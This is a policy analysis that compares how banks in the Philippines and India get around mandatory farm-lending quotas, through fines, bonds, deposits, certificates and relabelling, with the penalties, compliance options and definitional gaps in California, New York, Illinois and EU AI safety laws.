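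Gneezy and Rustichini's *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the study with records for each family. Late arrivals again rose after the fine began and stayed up when it ended, and families who had been late most often increased their lateness the most. However, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues put a similar situation to people in an online survey, and the fine reduced how late they expected to be. Answers to a hypothetical question are weaker evidence than observed arrivals, but the result is a reason not to treat the effect as a general law. Gneezy and Rustichini did not claim it was one, and thought a very large fine would probably have stopped lateness altogether.

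Banks may not respond to fines as parents do, and the Philippine figures include no period without a fine for comparison. The information effect is most likely to apply to companies. A company may be more careful when it fears an unspecified reaction from the state than when it knows the maximum penalty is $1 million.

### Fines in the AI laws

California penalizes large developers for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or their handling of it, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow their own framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million. Latham & Watkins give New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as Illinois's.

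Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The voluntary White House accord contains no fines.

The table compares the maximum penalty for one violation with the annual revenue of two developers, one at the $500 million threshold and a hypothetical one with $20 billion.

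| Instrument | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |
| White House accord | None | None | None |

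In Cooter's terms, the state fines are structured like sanctions, because a developer can owe a substantial sum as soon as it breaks the law. But they are capped, so a large developer that already expects the maximum fine pays nothing extra for skipping six months of safety testing instead of two weeks, whereas a Philippine bank that doubled its shortfall also doubled its fine.

Whether a $1 million fine is large enough to deter a developer depends on how much it would cost to comply. Good public figures for compliance costs are scarce. Latham & Watkins expected developers that already complied in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for most of the Illinois law, and no significant new spending for over a year, but it described the annual audit as a significant new obligation. If a quarterly risk summary costs $50,000 in staff time, even a 10% chance of a $1 million fine,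 an expected loss of $100,000, is reason enough to file it.

Delaying a release, however, can cost a developer far more than the state fines. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has a new model that would raise its revenue by 5%. Each week of delay would cost it about $19 million in revenue, and six more weeks of testing would cost $115 million. If it released the model early, in breach of its own framework, and all three states imposed their maximum fine for a repeat violation, it would owe $7 million. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The $115 million somewhat overstates the gain from releasing early, because a delay only postpones some sales and because revenue is not profit. Even so, the real gain would have to be about a sixteenth of that figure for the state fines to match it.

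The state fines look large enough to make companies file documents but, on their own, much too small to make a leading company hold back a valuable model. EU fines could be large enough to do that if the Commission were willing to use a good part of the range of fines available to it.

### Costs beyond the fine

The maximum applies to each violation, and a single course of conduct may contain several. A developer in Illinois that fails to publish its framework, omits a transparency report and misses all four quarterly risk summaries in a year would commit six violations. If every one after the first counts as a later violation, the maximum is $1 million plus five times $3 million, or $16 million. In California it would be $6 million. How high the total can go is uncertain, because a court might treat a three-month breach as one violation or as many. At $3 million each, it would take 39 violations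 to exceed the $115 million in the example.

Having to pull a model from the EU market would cost a provider more than either fine. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine one that does not comply. For a company with many European customers, a few months without sales there could easily cost more than 3% of turnover. For the three state laws, Latham & Watkins mention only civil penalties as the remedy.

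Bad publicity probably matters more to AI developers than it did to Philippine banks. So many banks paid fines every year that a fine presumably revealed little about any one bank, and depositors had no obvious reason to care about missing farm loans. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so a state lawsuit accusing one of them of ignoring its own safety plan would be national news, and the company's business customers would have to decide whether they still trusted it. Illinois's law makes such a breach harder to hide because it protects staff who report violations and will require developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report.

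The Illinois law gives people injured by a model no right to sue for a violation of the law itself. They could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a published plan that the company had ignored would be useful evidence. In a case with many deaths, damages could be far larger than any of these fines. But the threat of a lawsuit is strongest for harms that lawyers can trace to a particular model. It is also limited by what the company can pay, so a disaster with damages far beyond that amount deters the company no more than one with damages just large enough to bankrupt it.

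There has been little enforcement to test this against. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August. No fine under either law appears to have become public by early December 2026, and no developer is publicly known to have weighed a fine against compliance and chosen to pay. Eleven months is a short time for California to find a violation, investigate it and bring a case.

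## Buying bonds, deposits and certificates that count

A Philippine bank that did not want to lend to farmers could avoid the fine through alternative compliance, which meant putting its money into something else that counted. Of the P733.9 billion that banks counted towards the two quotas at the end of 2019, P364.1 billion was alternative compliance and P369.8 billion was direct loans, according to the Agricultural Credit Policy Council.

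### Farm bonds in the Philippines

The table divides the 2019 total by type of bank, in billions of pesos. The figures in the 2020 column come from Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *BSP Agri Agra Compliance Report 2020 2021* (2021).

| Type of bank | Direct loans, 2019 | Alternative, 2019 | Alternative share, 2019 | Alternative share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (universal and commercial) | 330.4 | 352.6 | 52% | 48% |
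| Thrift | 12.1 | 8.6 | 42% | 41% |
| Rural and cooperative | 27.4 | 2.9 | 10% | 12% |
| All banks | 369.8 | 364.1 | 50% | 47% |

The rural banks hardly used the alternatives, presumably because farmers were already their customers. About 94% of alternative compliance went towards the farm quota and very little towards the agrarian reform quota, where banks were furthest behind.

Under the first rules for the 2010 law, banks could buy bonds from the two state banks, Land Bank and the Development Bank of the Philippines, or other debt that the Department of Agriculture had accredited. They could also buy shares in the state crop insurer and in approved rural lenders, as Ramo reported in the Philippine Daily Inquirer. Some alternatives were real loans to businesses and agencies connected to farming. Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Amendments to the Rules and Regulations on the Mandatory Credit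 Allocation* (2021) lists loans for rural roads and loans to licensed rice millers and warehouses, and to companies that buy directly from farmers. The published totals combine these alternatives, so the share that went into bonds is unclear. The Inquirer's *Banks offer P200B for agri-agra boost* describes banks as simply investing in eligible government securities because they thought farm lending too risky.

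Banks paid fines even though bonds counted, partly because there were not enough eligible bonds, as the central bank's governor complained. From the end of 2018 to the end of 2019, the required total rose by P303 billion, direct lending rose by P26 billion, and alternative compliance did not rise. In terms of the bank's problem, bonds seem to have reached their cap, and nearly all of the increase in the requirement became shortfall.

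The other reason is price. A bank that missed the quota paid a fine of 0.5% a year, so it had no financial reason to buy an eligible bond that yielded more than half a point less than a comparable investment. This also limited how cheaply the state banks could borrow on farmers' behalf. Even if all P364.1 billion had been in bonds yielding half a point less, the banks would have given up only P1.8 billion a year.

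Before 2010 banks had more alternatives. Central bank rules in the Supreme Court E-Library show that banks could meet the agrarian reform quota with local government bonds, or with a P4 billion bond issue from Pag-IBIG, the state housing fund. In September 2000 banks reported P260 billion in compliance, equal to 29% of their loanable funds, when the law required 25%. But *Agri-Agra Law widens bad loans* (Torres, 2001) reported that banks had chosen to buy farm bonds instead of opening new credit lines for farm businesses and small firms.

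Under the 2010 law, loans for housing and education no longer counted, and by 2019 the compliance rate was 11.9%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the new law also changed which funds the quota covered. But a compliance rate can fall by more than half without any drop in lending to farmers if the regulator stops counting money that never reached them.

There is a reasonable case for generous alternatives to lending. The bankers' association told Torres that farming lacked the storage and marketing facilities that would make loans profitable, and a bond that finances a warehouse might do more to fix that than another loan to a farmer who lacks one. Villafuerte, a legislator quoted by the government's PPP Center, wanted the central bank to allow more alternatives because most banks would not accept the land certificates of agrarian reform beneficiaries as collateral. In 2021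 the central bank did allow more, dropping the accreditation requirement for debt securities and counting shares in companies that mainly do eligible farm business, according to Manila Bulletin's *BSP ups efforts for agri agra financing*.

The central bank was stricter about counting the same money twice. If a private bank buys P100 million of Land Bank bonds and Land Bank lends the proceeds to farmers, only the private bank can count the money under the 2021 rules. If both could, P100 million of farm credit would fill P200 million of quota. Similarly, a bank that rediscounts its farm loans, meaning it passes them to a large bank in exchange for cash, can no longer count them. According to The Daily Tribune (2023), the 2022 law kept the ban on double counting and also excludes the bond proceeds from the state banks' loanable funds. Selling farm bonds therefore doesn't raise the state banks'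 own quotas.

These rules prevent double counting but do not guarantee additional lending. If Land Bank uses bond money for loans it was going to make anyway, it can't count those loans towards its own quota, and it may have to make others to meet it. But if it already has more farm loans than its quota requires, it can assign the surplus to the bonds and lend nothing extra.

### India's low-interest deposits

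Indian banks that miss a lending target must deposit money in certain funds. The best known is the Rural Infrastructure Development Fund, which the government set up in 1995–96. It lends to state governments and state-owned companies to finish rural projects, according to the Indian Economic Service's *Priority Sector Lending (PSL)*, so money that a bank didn't lend to farmers may instead finance a road or an irrigation canal.

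These deposits pay less than the Bank Rate, the central bank's reference rate, and the gap widens with the shortfall. The Reserve Bank of India's *RIDF and other funds* (2014) set the gap at 2 percentage points for banks less than 5 points short of the overall target, 3 for those at least 5 but less than 10 points short, and 4 for those 10 or more points short. The same terms applied in September 2026. A bank that meets the overall target but misses a sub-target also gets the Bank Rate minus 2 percentage points.

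The Bank Rate rose to 6.25% on 4 December 2026, according to The Indian Awaaz's *Text of Policy Statement of RBI Governor* (2026). The table shows what a shortfall would cost a bank with a lending base of ₹100 billion if it had to deposit the full shortfall. It assumes the bank could otherwise earn 6.8%, the average return on Indian banks' investments in 2024–25 reported in the Reserve Bank of India's *Commercial Banks* (2025).

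| Shortfall (percentage points) | Deposit | Interest rate | Income lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ₹4 billion | 4.25% | ₹102 million |
| 6 | ₹6 billion | 3.25% | ₹213 million |
| 12 | ₹12 billion | 2.25% | ₹546 million |

A shortfall three times as large costs more than five times as much. The lower rate appears to apply to the whole deposit, so the loss also jumps at each boundary. A bank whose shortfall grows from 4.9 to 5 points loses about ₹178 million a year instead of ₹125 million. Even in the mildest case, the bank gives up 2.55% of its shortfall a year, about five times the Philippine fine. It also earns less than the 5.3% that banks paid on average for their funds in 2024–25.

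Deposits that banks make because of a lending shortfall count towards later targets. Under the Reserve Bank of India's directions, those placed with the state farm bank count as agricultural lending, and those placed with other agencies count as lending to small firms or for housing. The central bank also includes the deposits in the base it uses to calculate the target, which offsets part of the benefit.

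Take a bank with a base of 100 and priority loans of 37, three short of its target of 40. It moves 3 from government bonds into the fund. Its counted total rises to 40, and once the deposit enters the base, its target rises to 40% of 103, or 41.2. The bank is now short by 1.2 instead of 3, without making a new priority loan. In general, if L is its priority loans, B the rest of its base and D its deposits, it reaches the target when

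L + D ≥ 0.4 × (B + D)

Deposits of 5 are enough for this bank. It could then keep its actual loans at 37 for as long as the deposits lasted, although it would lose income on those deposits the whole time.

Not counting the deposits at all would be harsh, since a bank can't lend the same money to farmers while it sits in the fund. The sub-targets limit the damage from counting them, because a deposit with the farm bank helps a bank reach the 18% target for agriculture but not the sub-target for loans to small farmers.

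### India's tradable certificates

Since April 2016, an Indian bank that is short of priority loans has also been able to pay another bank for its surplus. The buyer gains the right to count some of the seller's loans, and the seller can no longer count them. The seller keeps the loans, the interest and the risk of default.

Suppose a rural bank has ₹1 billion more in small-farmer loans than its quota requires. It offers certificates for that amount on the central bank's trading platform, in lots of ₹2.5 million, and a city bank buys them all for ₹19.5 million, a premium of 1.95%. The city bank then adds ₹1 billion to its small-farmer total and the rural bank subtracts the same amount from its own, but nothing changes for the farmers.

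Every certificate expires on 31 March, the end of the financial year. A bank may sell certificates worth up to half of its previous year's priority lending before it makes the underlying loans. If it then misses its target, it may have to make the same low-interest deposits as any other bank that falls short. Because the central bank averages results over the four quarters, certificates bought in the last days of March add only a quarter of their face value to the year's result.

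All four kinds of certificate count towards the overall 40% target, and a general certificate counts only towards that. A micro-enterprise certificate also counts towards the sub-target for micro-enterprises, and an agriculture certificate also counts towards the agriculture target. A small-farmer certificate counts towards the overall and agriculture targets and the sub-targets for small farmers, non-corporate farmers and weaker sections. The table gives the average premium as a percentage of the amount of lending, from the Reserve Bank's 2025 report.

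| Certificate | 2020–21 | 2022–23 | 2024–25 | April–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Micro enterprises | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agriculture | 1.55 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Small and marginal farmers | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.77 |

Meeting the overall target now costs banks almost nothing. In 2024–25, a bank could cover a ₹1 billion shortfall against it for about ₹100,000, while covering the same shortfall in small-farmer lending cost 195 times as much.

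Because the certificates overlap, their prices also give a rough value for each duty. In April–September 2025, banks paid 0.01% for the overall target alone, another 1.29 percentage points for the loan to count as agriculture, and a further 1.47 points for it to count as small-farmer lending. A year earlier, the last two steps had cost 0.28 and 1.65 points. The small-farmer premium therefore rose from 1.94% to 2.77% entirely because agricultural lending in general became harder to supply. Growth in farm credit had slowed, which the Reserve Bank of India also mentions in connection with the earlier rise in the agriculture premium.

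The banks' lending figures fit these prices. In 2024–25, private banks averaged 44.3% against the overall target of 40%, which is cheap to meet. They had almost no surplus on the more expensive targets, averaging 17.9% against 18% for agriculture and 10.0% against 10% for small farmers. The Reserve Bank attributes the heavy trade in small-farmer certificates to the concentration of this lending in a few specialised banks.

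The trade can benefit everyone, since the premium gives the banks that know farmers best a reason to lend more. It is hard to know how much more they lend because of it. India's regional rural banks averaged 91.7% in priority lending in 2025–26 against a requirement of 75%, according to Outlook Business' *RRBs gross loans rise 10.3% to 5.78 lakh crore in FY26*. These banks exist to lend to farmers and villages, so they would have made many of the loans without selling a certificate. A premium of 2.77% is large enough to change some lending decisions, but a premium of 0.01% surely isn't.

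Certificates also avoid the worst accounting problem, because the seller subtracts exactly what the buyer adds, so trading alone cannot increase the total that banks report. Trading doesn't make any sub-target stricter or looser, so the sub-target for small farmers remains the main constraint on banks in this market. If India had only the overall target, banks could meet it with general certificates at almost no cost.

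### Buying other lenders' loans

Indian banks can also buy priority loans outright, buy securities backed by them, or lend to finance companies that lend the money on. Several banks could easily count the same loan this way. In January 2026 the Reserve Bank began to require outside auditors to certify that no other bank had claimed credit for a finance company's loans. It also limits how much lending through finance companies a bank may count. For most finance companies, the limit is 5% of the bank's priority lending in the previous year, so a bank with ₹40 billion of priority lending that year could count ₹2 billion.

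A bank can't count loans against gold jewellery that it buys from a finance company toward its lending quota, presumably because it is hard to tell whether the borrower used the money for farming. When a bank pays more than face value for a pool of loans, it can count only the amount the borrowers received.

In the United States, banks buy loans to improve their ratings under the Community Reinvestment Act. The 1995 rules treat a purchased loan much like one the bank made itself. Suppose a bank makes 100 mortgages to lower-income households and sells them to a second bank, which sells them to a third. Each bank may get credit for 100 loans in its own examination, though only 100 households have borrowed. India's certificates prevent this repeated counting because the seller has to give up the credit.

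A purchase can still help borrowers, because the first bank gets its money back and can make another 100 mortgages. The second sale helps them less, unless the second bank bought the mortgages only because it expected to resell them.

Banks can also buy mortgage-backed securities, which pass on the payments from a pool of home loans. If the pool consists mainly of loans to lower-income borrowers, the purchase can count as a community investment. Many of these securities carry a guarantee from a government-backed company and would easily find other buyers, so one more bank's purchase probably adds little benefit.

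The American agencies limit this route. A bank cannot claim investment credit for securities backed mainly by loans that already earned it lending credit. Under the usual scoring for large banks, investments are worth at most 6 of 24 points, while lending is worth 12. A bank that fails on lending cannot earn a satisfactory rating by buying investments.

The 2023 rewrite of the rules would have gone further by letting examiners ignore loans that a bank had bought mainly to improve its rating. It treated quick resale, or the same loans appearing in several banks' examinations, as warning signs. The Texas court blocked this version, so resale remains a weak point in the American system.

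### What an AI developer can sign, buy or file

No AI safety law lets a developer buy another company's surplus safety work, and allowing it would make little sense, because careful testing of one company's model does nothing to reduce the danger from another company's model. Trading suits lending quotas better, because a loan to one small farmer serves the quota's purpose about as well as a loan to another.

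AI developers can sign codes, buy certificates and, in some cases, file with one authority instead of another. The table shows the legal effect of each.

| Action | What it proves | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the EU code of practice | The company has promised to follow the code | The company can use the code to demonstrate compliance; no presumption that it complies |
| Obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside body found that the company's AI management system met the standard | None by itself under the EU rules for general-purpose models or the three state laws |
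| Meet a designated federal standard | The company met the federal requirement, if someone checks | Replaces the matching state duty |
| Sign the White House accord | The company has made a public promise | None by itself under the EU or state laws |

The EU code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs that chapter promises to write a safety framework, evaluate its models, and report to the Commission's AI Office, including about serious incidents. Signing costs almost nothing, but keeping these promises costs a good deal, so the code differs from a bond, which a bank can buy without having to do anything more.

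The Commission has said it will focus on whether signers keep to the code, and the Act lets it take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Commission can still find a signer in breach. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions.

Companies can choose which chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to sign. In July 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, and left out the chapters on copyright and transparency. This suggests that xAI wasn't choosing purely to avoid safety requirements. Meta declined to sign the code but still has to obey the EU AI Act.

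Signing the code was most valuable in its first year. The AI Office said it would treat signers who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, so a company could get some of the code's benefits before doing all the work. This was a sensible way to start a new system, and it ended in August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine took effect. If the Commission kept treating the signature itself as good evidence of compliance, signing would become a much cheaper substitute for safety work.

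ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and internal review. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. An outside auditor checks that the management system exists and works within the certificate's scope. The auditor does not test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company with a well-run process can still set its danger thresholds too high.

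California requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it incorporates national and international standards. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps with that part, but the developer still has to write the rest of the framework and follow it. Under European law, a developer that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers once the EU has formally adopted it, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

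Texas gives this kind of standard more legal force. Its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it finds a violation through internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. A company might adopt the framework mainly for legal protection, but to use the defence it also has to look for problems. A framework that helps it find them serves the legislature's purpose.

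Federal equivalence clauses are the part of AI safety rules closest to alternative compliance in banking. California's emergency services office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for incident reporting. A developer that declares to the office that it intends to follow the designated federal standard satisfies the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets that standard.

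This could save a company from reporting the same incident twice without any loss of safety. The main drawback is that the federal standard need not require a report to California, so state officials might learn about an incident later or not at all. That matters much more if the federal agency doesn't read the reports it receives and act on them.

California's clause has two protections that the Philippine bond route lacked. First, a developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it violates California law, whereas a private bank kept its credit toward the lending quota even if Land Bank used the bond money badly. Second, if the federal standard stops being equivalent, the state office must revoke the designation, and developers would have to go back to reporting under California's own rules.

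## Relabelling existing activity to fit the definition

A bank can also meet a quota with loans it already makes, if they can be fitted into the official definition of farm credit. India's definition was broad enough for banks to do much of this lawfully. Some relabelling did break the rule, but lending totals alone don't show which loans were relabelled unlawfully.

### Agribusiness loans as farm credit

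Indian banks have had an 18% target for agriculture since 1990. In 1993 the central bank split it, requiring at least 13.5% to go directly to cultivators and allowing at most 4.5% to be "indirect" lending to organisations that support farming, as Jumrani describes. These organisations included fertiliser dealers and the electricity boards that powered farmers' pumps. The Hindu's *How 'rural' is India's agricultural credit?* also lists suppliers of irrigation equipment and finance companies. A bank that already lent to an electricity board could therefore count the loan as agriculture without lending to any new farmers.

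In 2004 the Indian government promised to double farm credit within three years, which gave banks more reason to look for loans that counted as farm credit. *Bank Credit to Agriculture in India in the 2000s*, by Ramakumar and Chavan, reports that the indirect share of farm credit rose from 15.5% in 2000 to 27.9% in 2006, then fell to 18% by 2011. Indirect loans made up 26% of the growth in farm credit between 2002 and 2010. Large loans and loans from city branches also took a growing share, and Ramakumar and Chavan concluded that farm credit was moving away from small farmers and towards big urban businesses.

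The figures show where the credit went, but not how much of it was relabelled. A loan that lets a new fertiliser dealer open a shop is indirect, but it may also be a loan the bank would not otherwise have made. Direct lending also made up nearly three quarters of the growth.

A committee under M. V. Nair, the head of Union Bank of India, reviewed the loan categories. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee to Re-Examine the Existing Classification* (2012) found that a loan could be direct and still not reach the farmers who most needed credit. In March 2011, direct farm loans made up 11.25% of private banks' lending base, almost as much as the 12.03% at state-owned banks. But only a quarter of private banks' direct farm lending went to small and marginal farmers, compared with just over half at state-owned banks. These farmers made up 84% of farming households and received 5.71%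 of domestic banks' credit. The committee estimated that only 15% to 20% of them borrowed from these banks.

The 5.71% was up from 3.77% in 2007, which fits poorly with the claim that credit was moving away from small farmers. Neither way of identifying borrowers is ideal. The committee relied on banks' own reports, while Ramakumar and Chavan inferred who the borrowers were from loan sizes and branch locations over a longer period.

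The committee wanted to abolish the distinction between direct and indirect loans, because storage and transport also matter to farmers. It also wanted to reserve half of the 18% target for small and marginal farmers. The other 9% could have gone to anyone in agriculture, including companies. Agribusiness could then have filled twice as much of the target as before, but no bank could have reached 18% without lending to small farmers.

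The Reserve Bank merged the two categories and set a small-farmer target of 8% in 2019, which is now 10%. It has also reserved 14% for farmers who are not companies, so agribusiness can fill only 4 of the 18 percentage points, slightly less than under the 1993 rule. Private banks raised their small-farmer lending from 2.8% in March 2011 to an average of 10.0% in 2024–25, exactly the required level. Some of that increase may consist of certificates for other banks' loans.

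Banks can still count some lending to larger landowners as small-farmer lending. Under the Reserve Bank of India's current directions, a loan of up to ₹250,000 to someone who only keeps poultry or dairy cattle counts regardless of how much land the borrower owns. A loan to a farmers' company can count in full if small farmers hold at least 75% of the land.

Limits on loan size keep out the very largest borrowers. A farming company's ordinary loans count only up to ₹40 million in total, but a food processor's count up to ₹1 billion across all banks. That ₹1 billion adds as much to a bank's agricultural total as 4,000 loans of ₹250,000, so the sub-targets probably protect small farmers more than the size limits do. The Philippines instead widened its definition in 2022, adding highways and hospitals to the activities that count.

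### Loans against gold jewellery

Many Indian households borrow against gold jewellery. The lender can sell the gold if the borrower defaults, so it has little need to know what the money is for. It can therefore easily label the loan as farm credit, and the label is hard to check.

Until 2011, banks could lend to finance companies that made gold loans and count the loans as agricultural lending. Lele and Bhattacharya, in *RBI directive to trigger revamp of gold loan business*, put the gold-loan market at ₹800 billion, with finance companies holding over 32%, or more than ₹256 billion. An official at Muthoot Finance, one of these companies, told them that an agricultural loan from a bank cost 1 to 2 percentage points less than an ordinary one. On a bank loan of ₹1 billion, the label could save the finance company ₹10 million to ₹20 million a year, and the bank got credit towards its target,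 so neither had a reason to question the label.

In February 2011, the Reserve Bank of India's *Classification of loans against gold jewellery* stopped banks from counting loans to finance companies for gold lending toward their quotas. Banks could also no longer count gold loans they bought from those companies, either directly or as securities. According to Business Standard's *RBI clarifies stand on gold loan move*, the companies charged their customers high rates, and the central bank could not tell whether the money reached the intended borrowers. From April 2011, the Reserve Bank stopped counting loans through intermediaries in general.

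The wider ban did not last. The Nair committee argued that finance companies could reach borrowers whom banks could not, and proposed allowing such loans up to 5% of a bank's lending base. The present limit is much tighter. It is 5% of *priority* lending, which equals 2% of the base for a bank exactly on its 40% target. A loan that a finance company passes on to a farmer counts only up to ₹1 million per borrower.

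After the 2011 exclusion, banks could still lend against gold themselves and count the loans as agriculture if the borrower was a farmer. BloombergQuint's *RBI Working Group Suggests Reforms To Boost Agri Credit* reported that in 2019 a Reserve Bank working group wanted banks to flag these loans in their computer systems so that they could monitor how borrowers used the money. Five years later, according to Datta's *Larger gold loan players less impacted by Reserve Bank of India advisory*, banks still dominated farm lending backed by jewellery, while finance companies led in ordinary gold loans.

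The same working group at the Reserve Bank of India compared crop loans with what farmers spent on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. Crop loans came to 7.5 times the cost of inputs in Andhra Pradesh, 6 times in Kerala, 5 times in Goa and 4 times in Telangana, Tamil Nadu and Uttarakhand, while in several poorer states they were less than the cost of inputs. The group asked whether borrowers were using the money for farming. Four of these six states are in the south, where gold-backed farm loans are more common. But Uttarakhand is in the north, and subsidised interest on crop loans would attract people who wanted low-interest loans for other purposes, whether or not they pledged gold.

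The Centre for Financial Accountability's *One more attack on the farmers by the Govt* argues that taking the farm label away from gold loans would badly hurt small farmers in the south. Tenant farmers often lack the land documents that banks ask for, and jewellery may be the only security they have. A gold loan to one of them could be the kind of lending the quota was meant to encourage.

### When inspectors find a wrong label

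India's usual remedy for a misclassified loan is to stop counting it towards the bank's lending quota. In its *Annual Financial Inspection* (2011), the Reserve Bank of India told banks that it would add any misclassified loans its inspectors found to the bank's shortfall. At first it added them to the following year's shortfall, according to Business Standard's *RBI raps banks for misreporting loans to priority sector*. The Reserve Bank changed this in its *Annual Financial Inspection* (2012), and inspectors now correct the total for the year in which the bank made the error.

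If a bank with a target of 40 reports 43 and inspectors reject 2, its corrected total under the newer rule is 41 and it owes nothing. Under the 2011 rule, the rejected 2 could have required it to make deposits the next year, even though it had still met its target. The newer rule is fairer, but a bank with a comfortable surplus risks very little by labelling loans too loosely.

A bank with no surplus risks little more. If it reports exactly 40 and loses 2, it must make low-interest deposits for the missing 2, as it would have if it had honestly reported 38. At the 2.55% annual cost of a small shortfall, mislabelling ₹1 billion saves ₹25.5 million a year if nobody notices. With a 50% chance of detection, the bank still expects to save almost ₹13 million. Only a further penalty, or damage to its standing with the regulator, would make mislabelling not worth trying.

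In 2025 the Reserve Bank began to make mislabelling more expensive for some large banks. After its annual inspections, it told them to make extra provisions, setting aside profit against possible loan losses. The table shows the amounts the banks and the press reported.

| Bank | Extra provision | What the bank said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Axis Bank, October 2025 | ₹12.3 billion | It had discontinued the two types of crop loan involved and expected to recover the provision as borrowers repaid |
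| ICICI Bank, January 2026 | ₹12.8 billion | It would bring the loans into line as borrowers repaid or renewed them |
| HDFC Bank, January 2026 | ₹5 billion | Amount reported without a detailed explanation |

The Axis figures come from Outlook Business' *Axis Bank Q2 Profit Drops 25% as RBI-Mandated Provision Bites*. Mint also linked the provision to the reclassification of priority loans. The HDFC figure comes from Outlook Money's *RBI Flags Priority Sector Lending Lapses*.

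ICICI Bank gave the fullest account in its *Media conference call for quarter ended December 31, 2025* (2026). The Reserve Bank had found that the terms of some farm loans did not fully meet the requirements for agricultural priority lending. The portfolio under review was worth ₹200 billion to ₹250 billion, and ICICI had been making such loans since 2012. Sandeep Batra, an executive director, stressed that the loans were secured and that the way borrowers repaid them had not changed. When a reporter asked whether inspectors had raised the matter before, he said that discussions with the Reserve Bank were confidential.

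Neither side has explained publicly which terms were wrong, so this may have been an honest disagreement about the rules. The case still shows how long a doubtful label can last despite annual inspections. The provision cut ICICI's quarterly profit after tax by about 8%, to ₹113.2 billion, but the bank keeps the money and can add it back to profit later.

Certificate prices give a rough estimate of the label's value. At 2024–25 premiums, replacing the whole portfolio with certificates would have cost about ₹1 billion to ₹1.2 billion a year if it counted only as agriculture, and ₹3.9 billion to ₹4.9 billion if it counted as small-farmer lending. Such a large purchase would have pushed the price up.

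### Definitions that switch AI duties on and off

An AI developer may gain more than a bank from a favourable definition, because a model or event that falls outside the wording can be exempt from a duty entirely. The table shows the gaps in how California's law, which New York and Illinois follow closely, defines its main terms. Apart from the disputed OpenAI case below, no public evidence shows a developer using these gaps to escape a state duty.

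| Term | How a developer might stay outside it | What it would save |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Leave some computation out of the training total | All duties for that model |
| Large frontier developer | Keep revenue below $500 million, or stay formally independent of a richer partner | The safety framework and the summaries of internal risk |
| Substantially modified model | Describe an upgrade as routine | A new transparency report |
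| Deployment | Describe an early release as a test | The transparency report, until the full release |
| Catastrophic risk | Treat a danger as too small, too dispersed or already public | Assessing and planning for that danger |
| Critical safety incident | Describe an episode as test behaviour, or as a theft that hurt nobody | A report to the state within 15 days |

Engineers usually estimate the computation for a model's main training run as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

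But much of the computation in reinforcement learning generates the model's attempts at a task, and only part of it adjusts the parameters. A developer could argue that only the adjustments count as training. If they took a third of the reinforcement learning computation, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10²⁵, and the law would not cover the model. A court might well reject this argument, because California's text expressly includes reinforcement learning.

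A developer could also train a small model on text written by a much larger one. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the computation used to generate such synthetic data, while California's definition does not mention it. This helps most when all of a company's models are near the threshold. A company that has already trained one model far above the threshold remains a frontier developer, and gains only lighter obligations for its smaller models.

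A company would not get under California's revenue threshold by splitting in two, because the state adds up the revenue of all affiliates. But a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a very powerful model and still not count as large. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that passes $500 million during 2026 takes on the fuller duties only in 2027.

California does not define "substantially modified". The European Commission's guidelines cover a related question, which is when a company that adapts another company's model becomes responsible for it as a provider. This usually happens when the adaptation uses more than a third of the original's training computation. A company could therefore use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to adapt a model trained with 10²⁶ without exceeding that threshold, although the EU AI Act presumes that a new model trained with more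 than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

Under California's law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception lets outside testers examine a model before release. A developer would struggle to claim it for a "preview" offered to millions of paying customers, but might have a case for a release to a few thousand. Use inside the company is not deployment either, but a large developer must still summarize its assessments of the risks of internal use for the state.

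The definition of catastrophic risk counts only the harm from a single incident. If a model carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold. But a developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident and fell far below the threshold.

California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a larger gap, because the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could have its most dangerous model stolen and have no duty to report this to California until somebody was hurt. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

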